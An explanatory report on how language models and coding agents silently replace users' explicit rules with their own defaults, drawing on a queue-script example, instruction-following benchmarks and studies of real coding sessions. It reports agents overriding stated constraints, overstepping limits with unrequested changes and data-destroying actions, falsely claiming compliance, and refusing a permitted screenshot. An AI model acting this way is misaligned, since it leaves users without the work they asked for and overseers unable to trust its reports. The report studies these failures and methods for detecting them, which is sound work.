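# When language models replace explicit instructions with their own defaults

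## What it means to replace a stated rule with a default

Many instructions to a large language model specify how to do a task as well as what to produce, such as how often to check something, when to stop or what to print. Capable models sometimes carry out a more conventional version of such an instruction, even when the instruction is clear and they could easily follow it. The change is easy to miss because the result usually runs and often looks more professional than what the user asked for.

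### A constructed example

In a constructed example, a user asks a model for a script to monitor a message queue, where one program leaves work for another to collect. The script should read the number of waiting messages every 45 seconds, print a line only when the count changes, and stop after three empty readings in a row or after 20 minutes.

The model returns a neat script that waits 1 second after the first reading, then 2, then 4, and so on up to 60. The script stops at the first empty reading, logs every check, and includes the requested 20-minute limit. The model doesn't mention any changes in its note.

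Programmers call the growing wait exponential backoff. As the Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains, a client that repeats a failed call at once adds load to a server that may be failing because of load. Waiting longer after each attempt, up to a cap, avoids this. The software kits that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, supplies to programmers retry this way by default, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. This advice is about failed calls, not readings of a healthy queue, but some companies extend it to routine checking. Higgsfield's *Polling*, a guide for programmers who use that company's media-generation service, recommends starting at two seconds and gradually lengthening the interval to ten.

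The change has almost no benefit for this user. If the queue never empties, a 45-second interval gives 27 readings in 20 minutes, and the model's schedule gives 25. Seven of those 25 fall in the first 63 seconds, where the user wanted two, and the later gaps are a third longer than the user asked for. A user who meant to compare evenly spaced readings can no longer do so. The Amazon article correctly warns that many clients using fixed intervals can send their requests in the same second, but its remedy is a small random offset, which would have kept the interval at roughly 45 seconds.

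One empty reading is weak evidence that a queue is empty. In rare cases a queue returns an empty response while it still holds messages, and AWS's *Confirming that an Amazon SQS queue is empty* advises waiting until the counts have stayed at zero for several minutes. The user's three readings, spread over 90 seconds, are a modest version of that precaution. The model's script stops at the first empty reading, so it exits at once if the program that fills the queue has not started yet. Stopping early may save money, because AWS charges for checks that return no message, and AWS re:Post's *Why are my Amazon SQS charges higher than expected?* names these checks as the most common cause of a high request count. The user's rules also depend on one another. If the model had kept the three-reading rule and changed only the interval, three empty readings could have come within 3 seconds.

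Logging every check has a similar defense, since developers struggle to diagnose failures without logs. But too much logging puts extra load on the system and makes the record noisy and hard to analyze, as Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*. The user's preference also has a precedent in the "Rule of Silence", one of the Unix design rules in *Chapter 1. Philosophy* of Eric Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming*: "When a program has nothing surprising to say, it should say nothing." Extra output can also end up in someone's inbox. Debian's manual for cron, a tool that runs programs on a schedule, includes an example that mails any output to a named user. If our user runs the script that way, that person receives up to 25 lines of mostly unchanged numbers. Convention supports either choice, so the only basis for choosing between them is the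 user's instruction.

### Constraint, default and substitution

An explicit constraint, or rule, is a stated requirement on how to do a task, specific enough that someone can check whether the model followed it. "Every 45 seconds" qualifies, but "don't check too often" is too vague. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a guide to the company's coding tool, makes the same distinction when it recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly". In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, a study of instructions to coding tools, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test. The developer must state the instruction directly, it must describe a concrete behavior, and a reader must be able to verify compliance from the files the tool produced or modified. The last condition excludes some valid constraints, such as "Ask me before you delete anything", because the evidence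 of compliance is in the conversation and may not appear in the files.

A default is what a model does when no instruction covers a choice it has to make. It is specific to a model and a task, and it may differ from best practice or from how models generally behave. For example, Ouatiti and colleagues compared code changes by AI tools with changes by people in the same software projects. Where both added logging, the tools added 30% more log statements per thousand lines, but in 58.4% of the projects the tools changed logging less often than people did. It would therefore be misleading to say that models generally log too much. To learn the default for the queue script, one has to give the same model the same request without the rule, as the next section describes.

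A substitution occurs when a model does its default, or something close to it, instead of following an explicit constraint. The danger arises with against-prior rules, which require something other than the default. When a rule agrees with the default, the model can satisfy it just by doing what it would have done anyway. This may be why the script in the example kept the 20-minute limit. Higgsfield's guide recommends an overall time limit in the same list as the growing intervals, so a model that simply reproduced the customary pattern would also have included one. The limit is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the user.

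*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar concept, "default-driven override", in which a coding tool follows its trained default or general good practice instead of a preference the developer specifically stated. It is one of the causes of breakdowns that the paper identifies in 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding tools. In some examples, developers had restricted scripts to minimal code, but the tool added checks on data already known to be valid.

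### Four things that resemble substitution

A misunderstanding can disappoint the user in the same way. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked whether a web page could have pagination. The tool misread the ambiguous request and built a page that loads more content as the reader scrolls, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. In the queue example, "every 45 seconds" is not ambiguous in this way, but a model might take "empty" to mean that no messages are waiting when the user also meant to count messages that another program had picked up but not finished.

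Inability is easier to rule out in the example because the instructed fixed wait takes less code than a wait that doubles up to a ceiling. It is harder to rule out in other settings, such as when a model has to time the interval itself and has no clock. A model may also be wrong about what it can do. In one case that Tang and colleagues count as a default-driven override, a tool declined to take a screenshot although the software for taking one was available.

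A default can also fill a gap in the instructions. The user in the example never said which programming language to use or what to do if the connection drops. The model has to pick something, and its default is a sensible choice. Exponential backoff after a dropped connection would be good engineering and would contradict nothing in the request, though the same code could break a stated rule if used elsewhere.

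When the model announces a departure from the instruction, the user can accept or refuse it. For example, the reply could have opened by explaining that the script used growing waits to spare the server, and that changing one line would restore the 45-second wait. When a model changes what the user asked for without pointing it out, the change is a silent override, whether or not it leads to the model's default.

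In practice, these categories are hard to tell apart. When two researchers on Tang's team independently assigned causes to the same 100 episodes, their labels matched exactly only 65% of the time. One of the team's examples is debatable. A tool joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's command window did not accept, and the team's label includes default-driven override. The tool was clearly following a habit, but the developer had stated no rule about the symbol, so under the definitions here the tool filled a gap badly rather than overriding a rule.

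### Where defaults come from

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can contribute to its defaults. First, they train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing and public code. Common patterns in that code, such as backoff around a network call, often become likely continuations for the model.

The next stage is training on human preferences, in which people compare alternative answers to a request and the developers adjust the model toward the kind people favor. This stage produces much of a model's readiness to follow instructions, since people tend to prefer answers that do what they asked. But the comparisons can also reward style. A reviewer who glances at two scripts may well pick the one with careful logging and backoff without checking for the number 45.

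Developers also train on verifiable rewards, which a program computes from results such as whether the tests pass. Such a reward includes a constraint only if somebody wrote a check for it. A test that checks only whether the queue script eventually exits would pass both the faithful script and the faulty one. In the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) experiments, coding tools frequently overstepped limits on what they should touch while appearing to complete their tasks, and checks on the end result did not reveal it. The method itself does not favor the default, and a check on the interval would let training reward following "every 45 seconds."

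### Agents, harnesses and context files

In the queue example, the model only writes a script. Many people now also have an agent do the watching. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands and editing files, over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as changing the state of their surroundings and adapting to intermediate results. An agent asked to watch the queue carries out every wait and every reading itself, and it has to follow the user's rule throughout.

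A harness is the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools, runs its commands and decides when to call it again. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the harness also decides when to stop. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) adds that companies' ready-made harnesses are largely opaque to their users. A harness can carry defaults too, which matters when assigning blame. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a prompt that recommends waiting 20 to 30 minutes when the user starts a repeating task without giving an interval and there is no specific signal to watch. This default fills a gap because the user didn't specify a wait. If the user had asked for 45 seconds and the agent waited 20 minutes, that would be a substitution, and the harness would be a likely source.

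Stopping has the same complication. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compares frameworks for building agents and finds that most end a run on a signal from the model, such as a reply that calls no tool. One of them, Vercel's AI SDK, adds a default limit of 20 steps. An agent that spent one step on each reading would reach that limit after 14 minutes and 15 seconds, so the run would end before the user's 20 minutes were up even though the model had not replaced the user's instruction.

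Users report the behavior without drawing these distinctions. In *Agents refusing to follow instructions*, a January 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complained that the editor's agent went on to phases 2 and 3 of a plan after being told to do phase 1. The person who replied described this autonomy as part of the design and acknowledged that agents do not always follow rules, "especially when they directly conflict with the model's default behavior". The complaint is one person's account of one model, and it can't show whether the behavior came from the model or from the product's settings.

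To avoid repeating project instructions, developers put them in a context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent reads at the start of a session. The harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes the file to the model with a preamble that Xu and Wu (2026) quote in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*: "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." But Anthropic's user guide describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, it recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs regardless of what the model does.

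The preamble's confidence has some support. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on them, and 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Across the projects, each convention was sometimes the one in the file and sometimes the one in the code, so the agents must usually have followed the file even when it asked for a practice the model would not otherwise favor. The agents differed far more in whether they told the user about the conflict. Claude Code pointed it out in 79 of 80 runs, and Codex CLI in 2 of 80. The agents in these runs were mostly departing from the existing code rather than from the written rule, but the gap suggests that whether a user hears about a conflict depends heavily on the agent.

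### Four views of the cause

There are several explanations for why a model that can write a 45-second wait would write something else. One is that habits learned in training override the rule, so the model produces the familiar pattern even though it has taken in the instruction. Another is that the rule has less effect because it is one of many, appears far back in a long session, or requires a counter or a clock. Some researchers instead point to the pressure to finish. Training rewards completed tasks and prompts require them, so models tend to break rules that delay completion. Another view is that a good assistant should sometimes depart from the letter of a request, which would make some apparent failures sound judgment.

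Evidence on whether the model registered the rule helps to separate these views. If a model can accurately repeat the 45-second requirement but still writes increasing waits, it has not simply lost track of the rule. Another test is to use a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. It might recover a neglected rule by writing it down. It might also mention the rule and then give reasons for not following it, which would point toward judgment or the pressure to finish.

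The remedies that work also give evidence about the cause, some more than others. If repeating the rule just before the model needs it restores compliance, the rule's influence had probably faded. If explaining the reason for the 45 seconds works better than repeating the number, the model was probably weighing the rule against what it took to be the user's purpose. A program that rejects any script with the wrong interval may work under all four views, so its success would reveal little about the cause.

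## How a substitution is detected

To detect a substitution, a tester has to show both that the model broke the rule and that it followed its default instead. Even the broken rule can be hard to see. A tester who counted the queue script's readings would find 25 in 20 minutes instead of 27 and might blame a slow connection. The average gap is also close to what it should be, at about 48 seconds instead of 45. The fault is obvious from the individual gaps between timestamps, which should all be 45 seconds but are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 60.

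### Tests for the queue script

The tester can get those timestamps by connecting the script to a stand-in queue, a small program that returns whatever counts the tester chooses and records the time of each request. The script's output can't supply them, because a faithful script prints only when the count changes. If the test runs in real time, it needs some tolerance, because a script that waits 45 seconds after each reply will have gaps slightly longer than 45. Two seconds is enough and still rejects every gap in the model's schedule. Searching the code for the number 45 would be quicker but less reliable, because the number could be in a comment, or the script could use it as the first wait and then double it.

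The user asked for the script to stop after three empty readings in a row. To test this, the stand-in queue returns one empty reading and then a full one. A script that follows this instruction continues, while the model's script exits before it makes the second request. A longer sequence of two empty readings, a full one and another empty one catches a script that counts empty readings in total, because it stops at the third empty reading even though the three weren't consecutive. The test should end with three consecutive empty readings, because a script that never stops would pass everything before that.

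To test the rule that the script prints only when the count changes, the tester first holds the count constant. If the stand-in queue reports 12 messages ten times, the model's script prints ten lines, while a script that follows the rule prints nothing after the first reading. The user's wording doesn't settle whether the first reading is itself a change, so the test should accept one opening line. The tester then raises the count to 13 and checks for exactly one new line, because a script that never prints anything would pass the first step.

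The allowance for an opening line matters because a checker can be wrong too. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own code, calls this kind of error an instruction–verifier mismatch. It occurs when a checker tests behavior the instruction doesn't specify, or rejects a solution the instruction permits.

Testers tend to blame the model for such errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes tasks in which coding agents revive defunct software. The tasks' developers found 28 defects in their checkers, 24 of which denied credit for correct work. In all but one case, they had first attributed the discrepancy to the model. As a safeguard, they then solved every case by the method the specification prescribed and compared the result with the required accuracy. The prescribed methods did not meet four of the tolerances.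 For the queue script, the equivalent is to write a faithful version by hand and run the tests on it before running them on any model's version.

### When the harness is at fault

If an agent does the monitoring itself, the software around it can also cause a missed check. A user described such a case in *Agent background shell for monitored loops dies before first sleep interval fires*, a 2026 thread on the Cursor forum. The user wanted hourly checks on a system during a software release. The agent started a background process that would repeatedly sleep for 3,600 seconds and then print a marker line, and Cursor was supposed to wake the agent whenever the line appeared. The process died after about four minutes, before it printed the line, so the agent never woke, although the loop still looked active.

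The agent's command contained the right interval, so the agent had not ignored the instruction. Cursor's staff explained that a background process may not survive once the agent's turn ends and the session goes idle, and they confirmed the behavior as a bug. Short intervals worked because the marker line woke the agent before the session went idle. Someone who saw only whether the checks ran could therefore easily have concluded that the agent followed an instruction to check every second but ignored one to check every hour.

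To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the readings, a record of the commands the agent issued, and each process's start and end times. If the command was correct but the process died, the likely cause is the harness. If the command had the wrong interval, the likely cause is the model, unless the harness's prompt recommended that interval.

### Withheld-rule runs

To check whether the model's default caused a confirmed failure, the tester deletes only the words "every 45 seconds" from the request and runs it again. This is called a withheld-rule run. Both versions need several runs because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

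Suppose a model is told to use 45-second waits but writes growing waits in some runs. If it also writes growing waits in nearly every run without the rule, those failures are substitutions, because they match what the model does by default. If it normally wrote a fixed 30-second wait, the growing waits would be a different kind of error. And if it used 45-second waits even without the rule, its success with the rule would not show whether it follows instructions.

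*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a related design on small language models. Each model receives the same input twice, once with the standard instruction for the task and once with a clearly defined alternative. The experimenters compare both responses with the standard answer. A model that gives the standard answer under the alternative instruction has ignored that instruction and done the usual task. This is simpler than testing the queue script because the experimenters know the default response in advance. For an open-ended job such as writing a script, they have to observe it.

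Testing only one instruction can give a very misleading picture of how well models comply. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models complied in 97% of sessions when told to give a rationale for their work, which the paper describes as something they already tend to do. When another task required them to mask personal data before analyzing it, they skipped the masking in 96% of sessions.

### From IFEval to IFBench

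Most published scores for instruction following come from tests that don't also run the prompts with the rule withheld. The usual design goes back to *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark IFEval. It has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or a ban on commas. GPT-4, then a leading model, followed every such instruction in 76.89% of the prompts.

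That figure uses strict checking, in which the program examines the response exactly as the model wrote it. Strict checking can fail a response for a trivial reason. If the user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds the sentence, the formatting marks prevent an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also tries the check after removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. The response passes if any version passes. GPT-4's score rose to 79.30% with loose checking. But loose checking can wrongly pass a response. For example, one that exceeds a word limit may pass after the program removes a line.

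Some of the original checks were wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a prompt that required the "#" character at least four times, although the checking program could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt told the model to repeat a sentence word for word, commas included, and also to avoid commas. Such cases were few, and careful checkers can be very accurate. For *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), reviewers labeled responses by hand without seeing the programs' results. After one bug fix, 18 of the 19 audited programs matched the labels exactly. The remaining program, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of fifteen responses, possibly because that rule requires some understanding of the text.

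By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned IFEval's particular instructions rather than a general skill. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. *STAIF* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, under strict checking, scored 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench. Part of this drop probably reflects difficulty rather than overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included hard constraints.

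Scores have since risen a great deal. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard of independently run tests, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index of model ability in June because the test no longer separated the leading models well. Scores on the older IFEval are closer to the maximum. LLM Stats, a site that compiles scores, lists 95.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, the highest result for an open-weight model as of June 2026.

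These high scores don't carry over to every arrangement of rules. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on drafting documents. In some tasks, each rule applied to one section, such as a requirement to write that section in German. In others, every rule applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the section rules and 0.71 on the whole-document rules. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 and 0.65. No model scored above 0.85 on any set of whole-document tasks, even though those tasks contained far fewer rules.

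A checker that tests only the rule can also pass a response that fails the task. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with rewards from their checking programs. When one of these models received a word problem about the price of flowers and a list of words to include, it printed the words over and over and never solved the problem. The queue script that passes the silence test by printing nothing has a similar flaw, and the remedy in both cases is to test the job as well as the rule.

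IFEval can also give a model credit for following an instruction that had no effect on its answer. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a place and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer is about a dozen words long, so almost any model would have stayed under the limit without seeing it.

### Harness-IF

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that addresses this problem directly. They surveyed context files and similar documents in public software projects and compiled 642 rules, each narrow enough to be judged separately. They wrote 60 coding tasks that unfold over several user messages. Each task gives the agent 25 to 35 rules and can test 10 to 27 of them. In all, 256 rules received verdicts. Twelve models attempted every task three times, for 2,160 runs.

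The scoring leaves out a rule when a run gives the agent no occasion to apply it. If one missing file would break several rules at once, only the most serious failure counts, so that a single omission isn't counted several times. These exclusions left 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts.

To find the defaults, Huang and colleagues had nine models perform tasks without being given the rule. When at least five of the nine behaved the same way, the researchers labeled the rule by comparing it with that behavior. This evidence covers 287 rules, and most of the other labels come from the researchers' earlier judgments. The final library contains 282 rules that go against the default, 115 that agree with it and 245 that are neutral.

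The two main measures use the same verdicts. For a model a, let E(a) be the set of all pairs of a task i and a rule r that received a pass or fail, with each repeated attempt counted separately. Let z(a, i, r) be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let P be the set of against-prior rules. Then:

Accuracy(a) = [sum of z(a, i, r) over all pairs in E(a)] ÷ [number of pairs in E(a)]

Against-prior accuracy(a) = [sum of z(a, i, r) over pairs in E(a) with r in P] ÷ [number of pairs in E(a) with r in P]

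Across the twelve models, accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and against-prior accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. Against-prior accuracy was lower for every model, by an average of 5.81 points. The gap ranged from 3.6 points for GLM-5.1 to 7.4 for Seed-2.0-Pro.

The 5.81 points understate the contrast, because the against-prior verdicts are also part of overall accuracy. They account for 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, a share of 51.7%. Overall accuracy is therefore a weighted average:

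Accuracy = 0.517 × (against-prior accuracy) + 0.483 × (accuracy on all other rules)

Subtracting against-prior accuracy from both sides gives 5.81 = 0.483 × (accuracy on other rules − accuracy on against-prior rules), so accuracy is about 12 points lower on against-prior rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on both measures, and the same calculation puts its accuracy at roughly 94% on the other rules and 78.6% on the against-prior rules.

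This is good evidence that ordinary scores overstate how well models follow rules that ask for something unusual, but weaker evidence of substitution. The verdicts show only that a model broke a rule, not what it did instead, so some against-prior failures may have been mistakes. Against-prior rules could also be harder for reasons unrelated to the models' defaults, such as requiring more work.

The labels are also imperfect. Each model has its own defaults, but Huang and colleagues gave each rule a single label for all twelve models. Only 44.1% of the against-prior verdicts rely on labels supported by runs in which the rule was withheld. Another 46.5% rely on labels from earlier judgments, and the origin of the remaining labels is unknown. Some of the models that helped set the labels also took the test. This overlap does not appear to have created the gap, which still averaged 5.63 points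 among the seven models that had no part in the labeling.

Rules about output had the lowest pass rate, 70.9%, and were the weakest type for 11 of the 12 models. Quantitative limits had the highest, 82.6%. If the queue script followed this pattern, the instruction to print only on a change would be more likely to be broken than the 20-minute limit. But the categories are broad, and an unusual number may be much harder to keep than a typical one.

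The agents broke rules that required an action or set a minimum about as often as rules that forbade something or set a maximum, at rates of 23.8% and 20.8%. The first kind accounted for 77.1% of the 8,440 failures and the second for 20.8%, mostly because the agents faced more than three times as many rules of the first kind. A tester should therefore check for both kinds of failure. In the queue example, stopping after one empty reading falls short of a required minimum, and logging every check does something the user ruled out.

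### Where the user puts the rule

An agent can receive a rule in the user's message, a context file, the developer's system prompt, or the description of a tool or a skill (a reusable set of instructions for a type of job). In the main test, agents followed 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions, 79.1% in context files and 73.6% in system prompts, but only 54.5% in the user's own messages. These figures aren't directly comparable, because every rule that Huang and colleagues placed in a user message was against-prior, while the other locations had a mixture. The gap therefore doesn't show that users should put their rules elsewhere. Even for against-prior rules, 54.5% is low, since the twelve models averaged about 72% on such rules overall, but the rules in user messages were different from those in other locations and may have been harder.

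To compare locations more fairly, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they gave agents two incompatible rules in two locations and recorded which one the agent followed. In other runs they swapped the rules, so that neither location benefited from having the more natural one. Across 889 decisive runs, the system prompt, the context file and the user's message tied for the strongest influence, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. If position alone decided which rule the agent followed, the user's message should have had more influence than any other location, because it came latest in the text that the agent read.

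This experiment used four pairs of rules and nine older models, and only six of the models individually reproduced the overall order. Unlike the main test, it put rules in direct conflict. Agents kept 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions when nothing contradicted them, but usually didn't follow them when another rule did. Someone testing the queue script should therefore keep the 45-second rule in the same place in every run and check that no other file contradicts it.

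### How reliable judge models are

Programs can't check every rule in Harness-IF, because some, such as a rule that a summary be concise, call for judgment. The benchmark's weakest point is its reliance on a judge model, GPT-5.2, which took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. A majority of three votes decided each one.

Huang and colleagues tested it by giving 200 of the verdicts to another judge, Claude Opus 4.7. In 84 cases at least one judge found no opportunity to apply the rule, lacked evidence or returned an error. On the remaining 116 the two judges agreed 62.1% of the time. That is worse than it sounds, because two judges who both pass most responses will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

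κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.163, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Changing the judge also shifted individual models' pass rates, from a 40-point drop to a 33-point rise, though each model had only about ten verdicts. Human reviewers agreed somewhat better with an earlier version of the automatic scoring, on 69.0% of 919 verdicts (κ = 0.515).

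The ranking of the twelve models therefore deserves little confidence. Another reason to doubt it is that a model's score on a single task varied by an average of 15.6 points over its three attempts, while only 13.7 points separated the best model from the worst overall.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 rules, using responses that people had labeled as keeping, partly keeping or breaking the rule. The judges were less reliable on the broken and partly kept rules, which were also rarer. Since 555 of the 653 rules were labeled as kept, a judge that approved everything would be right 85% of the time and would never detect a substitution. The three human annotators agreed closely on a shared sample, with a kappa of about 0.88. People can therefore apply such rules consistently, at least to short texts, which are easier to assess than a long record of an agent's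 actions.

How reliable judge models look also depends on which failures they are tested on. *SEQUOR* (2026) paired 500 rules with 500 tasks and had models write one answer that deliberately kept the rule and one that deliberately broke it, to verify that judges could tell them apart. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that deliberate failures may not resemble the ones models produce naturally. It used real responses and kept only verdicts on which four judge models had initially disagreed. On the hardest of these, GPT-5.1 was right 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 56%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures overstate the error rate on typical verdicts, because the test includes only disputed ones. But a silent override is likely to be hard to judge, because the result looks competent.

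The main finding of Harness-IF holds when the judge's verdicts are excluded. Programs alone decided 5,013 of the verdicts, and on those, against-prior accuracy was on average 13.09 points below overall accuracy. Every model again did worse on against-prior rules. The gap is larger than the earlier 5.81 points partly because only 977 of these verdicts (19.5%) concerned against-prior rules, so they lowered overall accuracy less than in the full set. The calculation used earlier puts accuracy on against-prior rules about 16 points below accuracy on the others in this subset, compared with about 12 in the full set.

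An unreliable judge could account for some of that remaining difference. If a judge reverses a fraction e of its verdicts at random, the measured gap between two groups of rules shrinks to (1 − 2e) times the true gap. With one verdict in eight reversed, a true gap of 16 points would be measured as 12. The two sets contain different rules, so the comparison can't establish that this happened, but it does make it unlikely that the judge produced the gap. The program-checked verdicts also cover the kind of rule in the queue script, where timestamps and printed lines can show whether the rule was followed without a judge.

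## How often agents break explicit rules in real software work

In the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common problem was an agent breaking a constraint the developer had set. Records of real work like these are closer to what users experience than benchmarks, where researchers choose the rules and tasks, but they make it harder to tell why an agent failed.

### Problems that developers noticed

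The sessions come from 1,639 software projects. Developers saved 14,789 of the sessions with a tool called SpecStory and published them alongside their code. The other 5,785 come from SWE-chat, a collection that developers chose to make public in early 2026. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor, and others ran one from the command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs.

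Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to review each full session and record every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Each record had to quote the conversation. This produced 29,896 episodes, but many were mistaken. Some described behavior that hadn't bothered the developer, and others described skipped steps that might only have been missing from the log. The researchers then used the same model to discard records that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118. Two reviewers checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2, so it probably misses few visible complaints.

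The agent violated a constraint in 38.33% of the episodes, misread the developer's intent in 26.95%, misreported its own work in 22.58% and wrote faulty code in 17.82%. An episode can have several labels. There were about 6,200 constraint violations, or three for every ten sessions. These figures don't show what share of rules agents break, because nobody counted the rules they kept.

The label is also slightly broader than this report's definition of "explicit constraint". In the paper's main example, an agent destroyed user data by changing a login system's settings, then proposed changes that would have destroyed data again. According to the paper, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible, so the developer apparently had not stated it at the start.

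Constraint violations made up 49.49% of problem episodes in command-line sessions and 32.26% in editors, but they were less frequent per turn on the command line. Problems of all kinds occurred at a combined rate of 0.051 per turn there, compared with 0.132 in editors. Given those shares, that is roughly 2.5 constraint violations per 100 turns on the command line and 4.3 in editors. The command-line share is higher partly because faulty code was a much rarer complaint there. The per-turn rates don't show which setting is more reliable, because a command-line turn may involve far more work.

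Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell while the share involving constraint violations rose, both in editors and on the command line. Agents may still have become better at following rules, since the share would also rise if violations declined more slowly than other episodes. The paper doesn't report the rate of violations per turn over time. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favor correct code because a program can test it more easily than it can test whether an agent kept a developer's constraints.

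### The 2.44% attributed to defaults

Tang and colleagues attributed only 2.44% of episodes, fewer than 400, to a default overriding the developer's stated preference, and 36.49% to "instruction-following failure". Within constraint violations alone, the figures were 4.91% and 73.68%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that such substitution is rare and that most broken rules have some other cause.

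But the labeling instructions reserve "instruction-following failure" for cases where the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and no more specific cause, such as ambiguity, lost context or a default, explains why. A failure caused by a default would get this label too if the conversation didn't reveal the cause.

Often you can't tell from a conversation whether a default caused the violation, and the study had no runs with the rule withheld for comparison. The labeling model also saw only a description of each episode and some quoted lines. Suppose the user of the queue script complained, "I said every 45 seconds." A labeler who knew that growing waits are customary could reasonably blame a default, while another could reasonably see only a clear instruction that the agent had failed to follow.

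The paper reports that direct evidence in the log supports 94.18% of the residual labels. However, a quotation from the log can show that an instruction was clear and that the agent broke it, but can't rule out that a default was involved. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Such workflows are common professional practice, so the agent seems to have replaced the instruction with a default, yet the paper discusses this case separately from the default-driven ones.

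The cause labels are also the second least accurate of the six kinds in the study. In a sample of 100 episodes, 72% of them matched the labels that two researchers had agreed on. That result is almost no evidence of how accurate the default label is, because a random sample of 100 would contain only two or three such episodes. When Claude Opus 4.8 labeled the same episodes as GPT-5.4, the two models agreed on the cause 60% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about each aspect of an episode in a separate prompt, its cause labels matched its original ones only 61% of the time.

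The residual category is so large that a modest error in it would change the result considerably. If one in ten of its episodes were really substitutions, the share attributed to defaults would rise from 2.44% to about 6%. If half were, it would be about 21%. Some episodes in the 2.44% may also be mislabeled, such as the incompatible command symbol described earlier, where the developer had stated no rule. The 2.44% is therefore best read as the share of complaints in which a labeler could see the agent following a default, and it is a poor estimate of how often substitution happens.

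The study also excludes anything developers didn't complain about. There is no episode to label if the queue user never looks at the timestamps, or notices the growing waits and fixes them without complaining. Tang and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small coding fault, so the 38.33% may overstate how common constraint violations are relative to other problems. Substitutions are still probably undercounted, because their results tend to look competent.

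Agents can overstep without obvious signs of failure. In the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* experiments, they made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59.33% of cases on coding tasks. On system tasks, they created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs. These are the highest rates observed, not typical ones. Agents rarely altered the code's public interfaces, where changes would be more likely to cause visible failures because other programs rely on them.

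### False reports of compliance

A developer who doesn't inspect the work depends on the agent's account of it. In 27.56% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also violated a constraint and claimed to have met the developer's condition when the conversation showed it hadn't. That amounts to about 1,000 episodes, or one in six constraint violations. The true number is probably higher, because this count includes only the false reports that developers caught.

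A false report is worse than a silent override because it gives the developer a reason not to check. The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting rose over the period, but the rise wasn't statistically significant within editor or command-line sessions taken separately. Part of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where false reports made up a larger share of the problems.

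In most episodes, developers lost only time and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, and did so unprompted in 2.99%. The second figure is a poor measure of how often agents correct themselves, because the study looked for problems that developers had raised and so would seldom include mistakes that agents noticed first.

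### Context files compared with agents' changes

Voria and colleagues compared the rules in context files with the changes agents made. Their data cover 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 projects.

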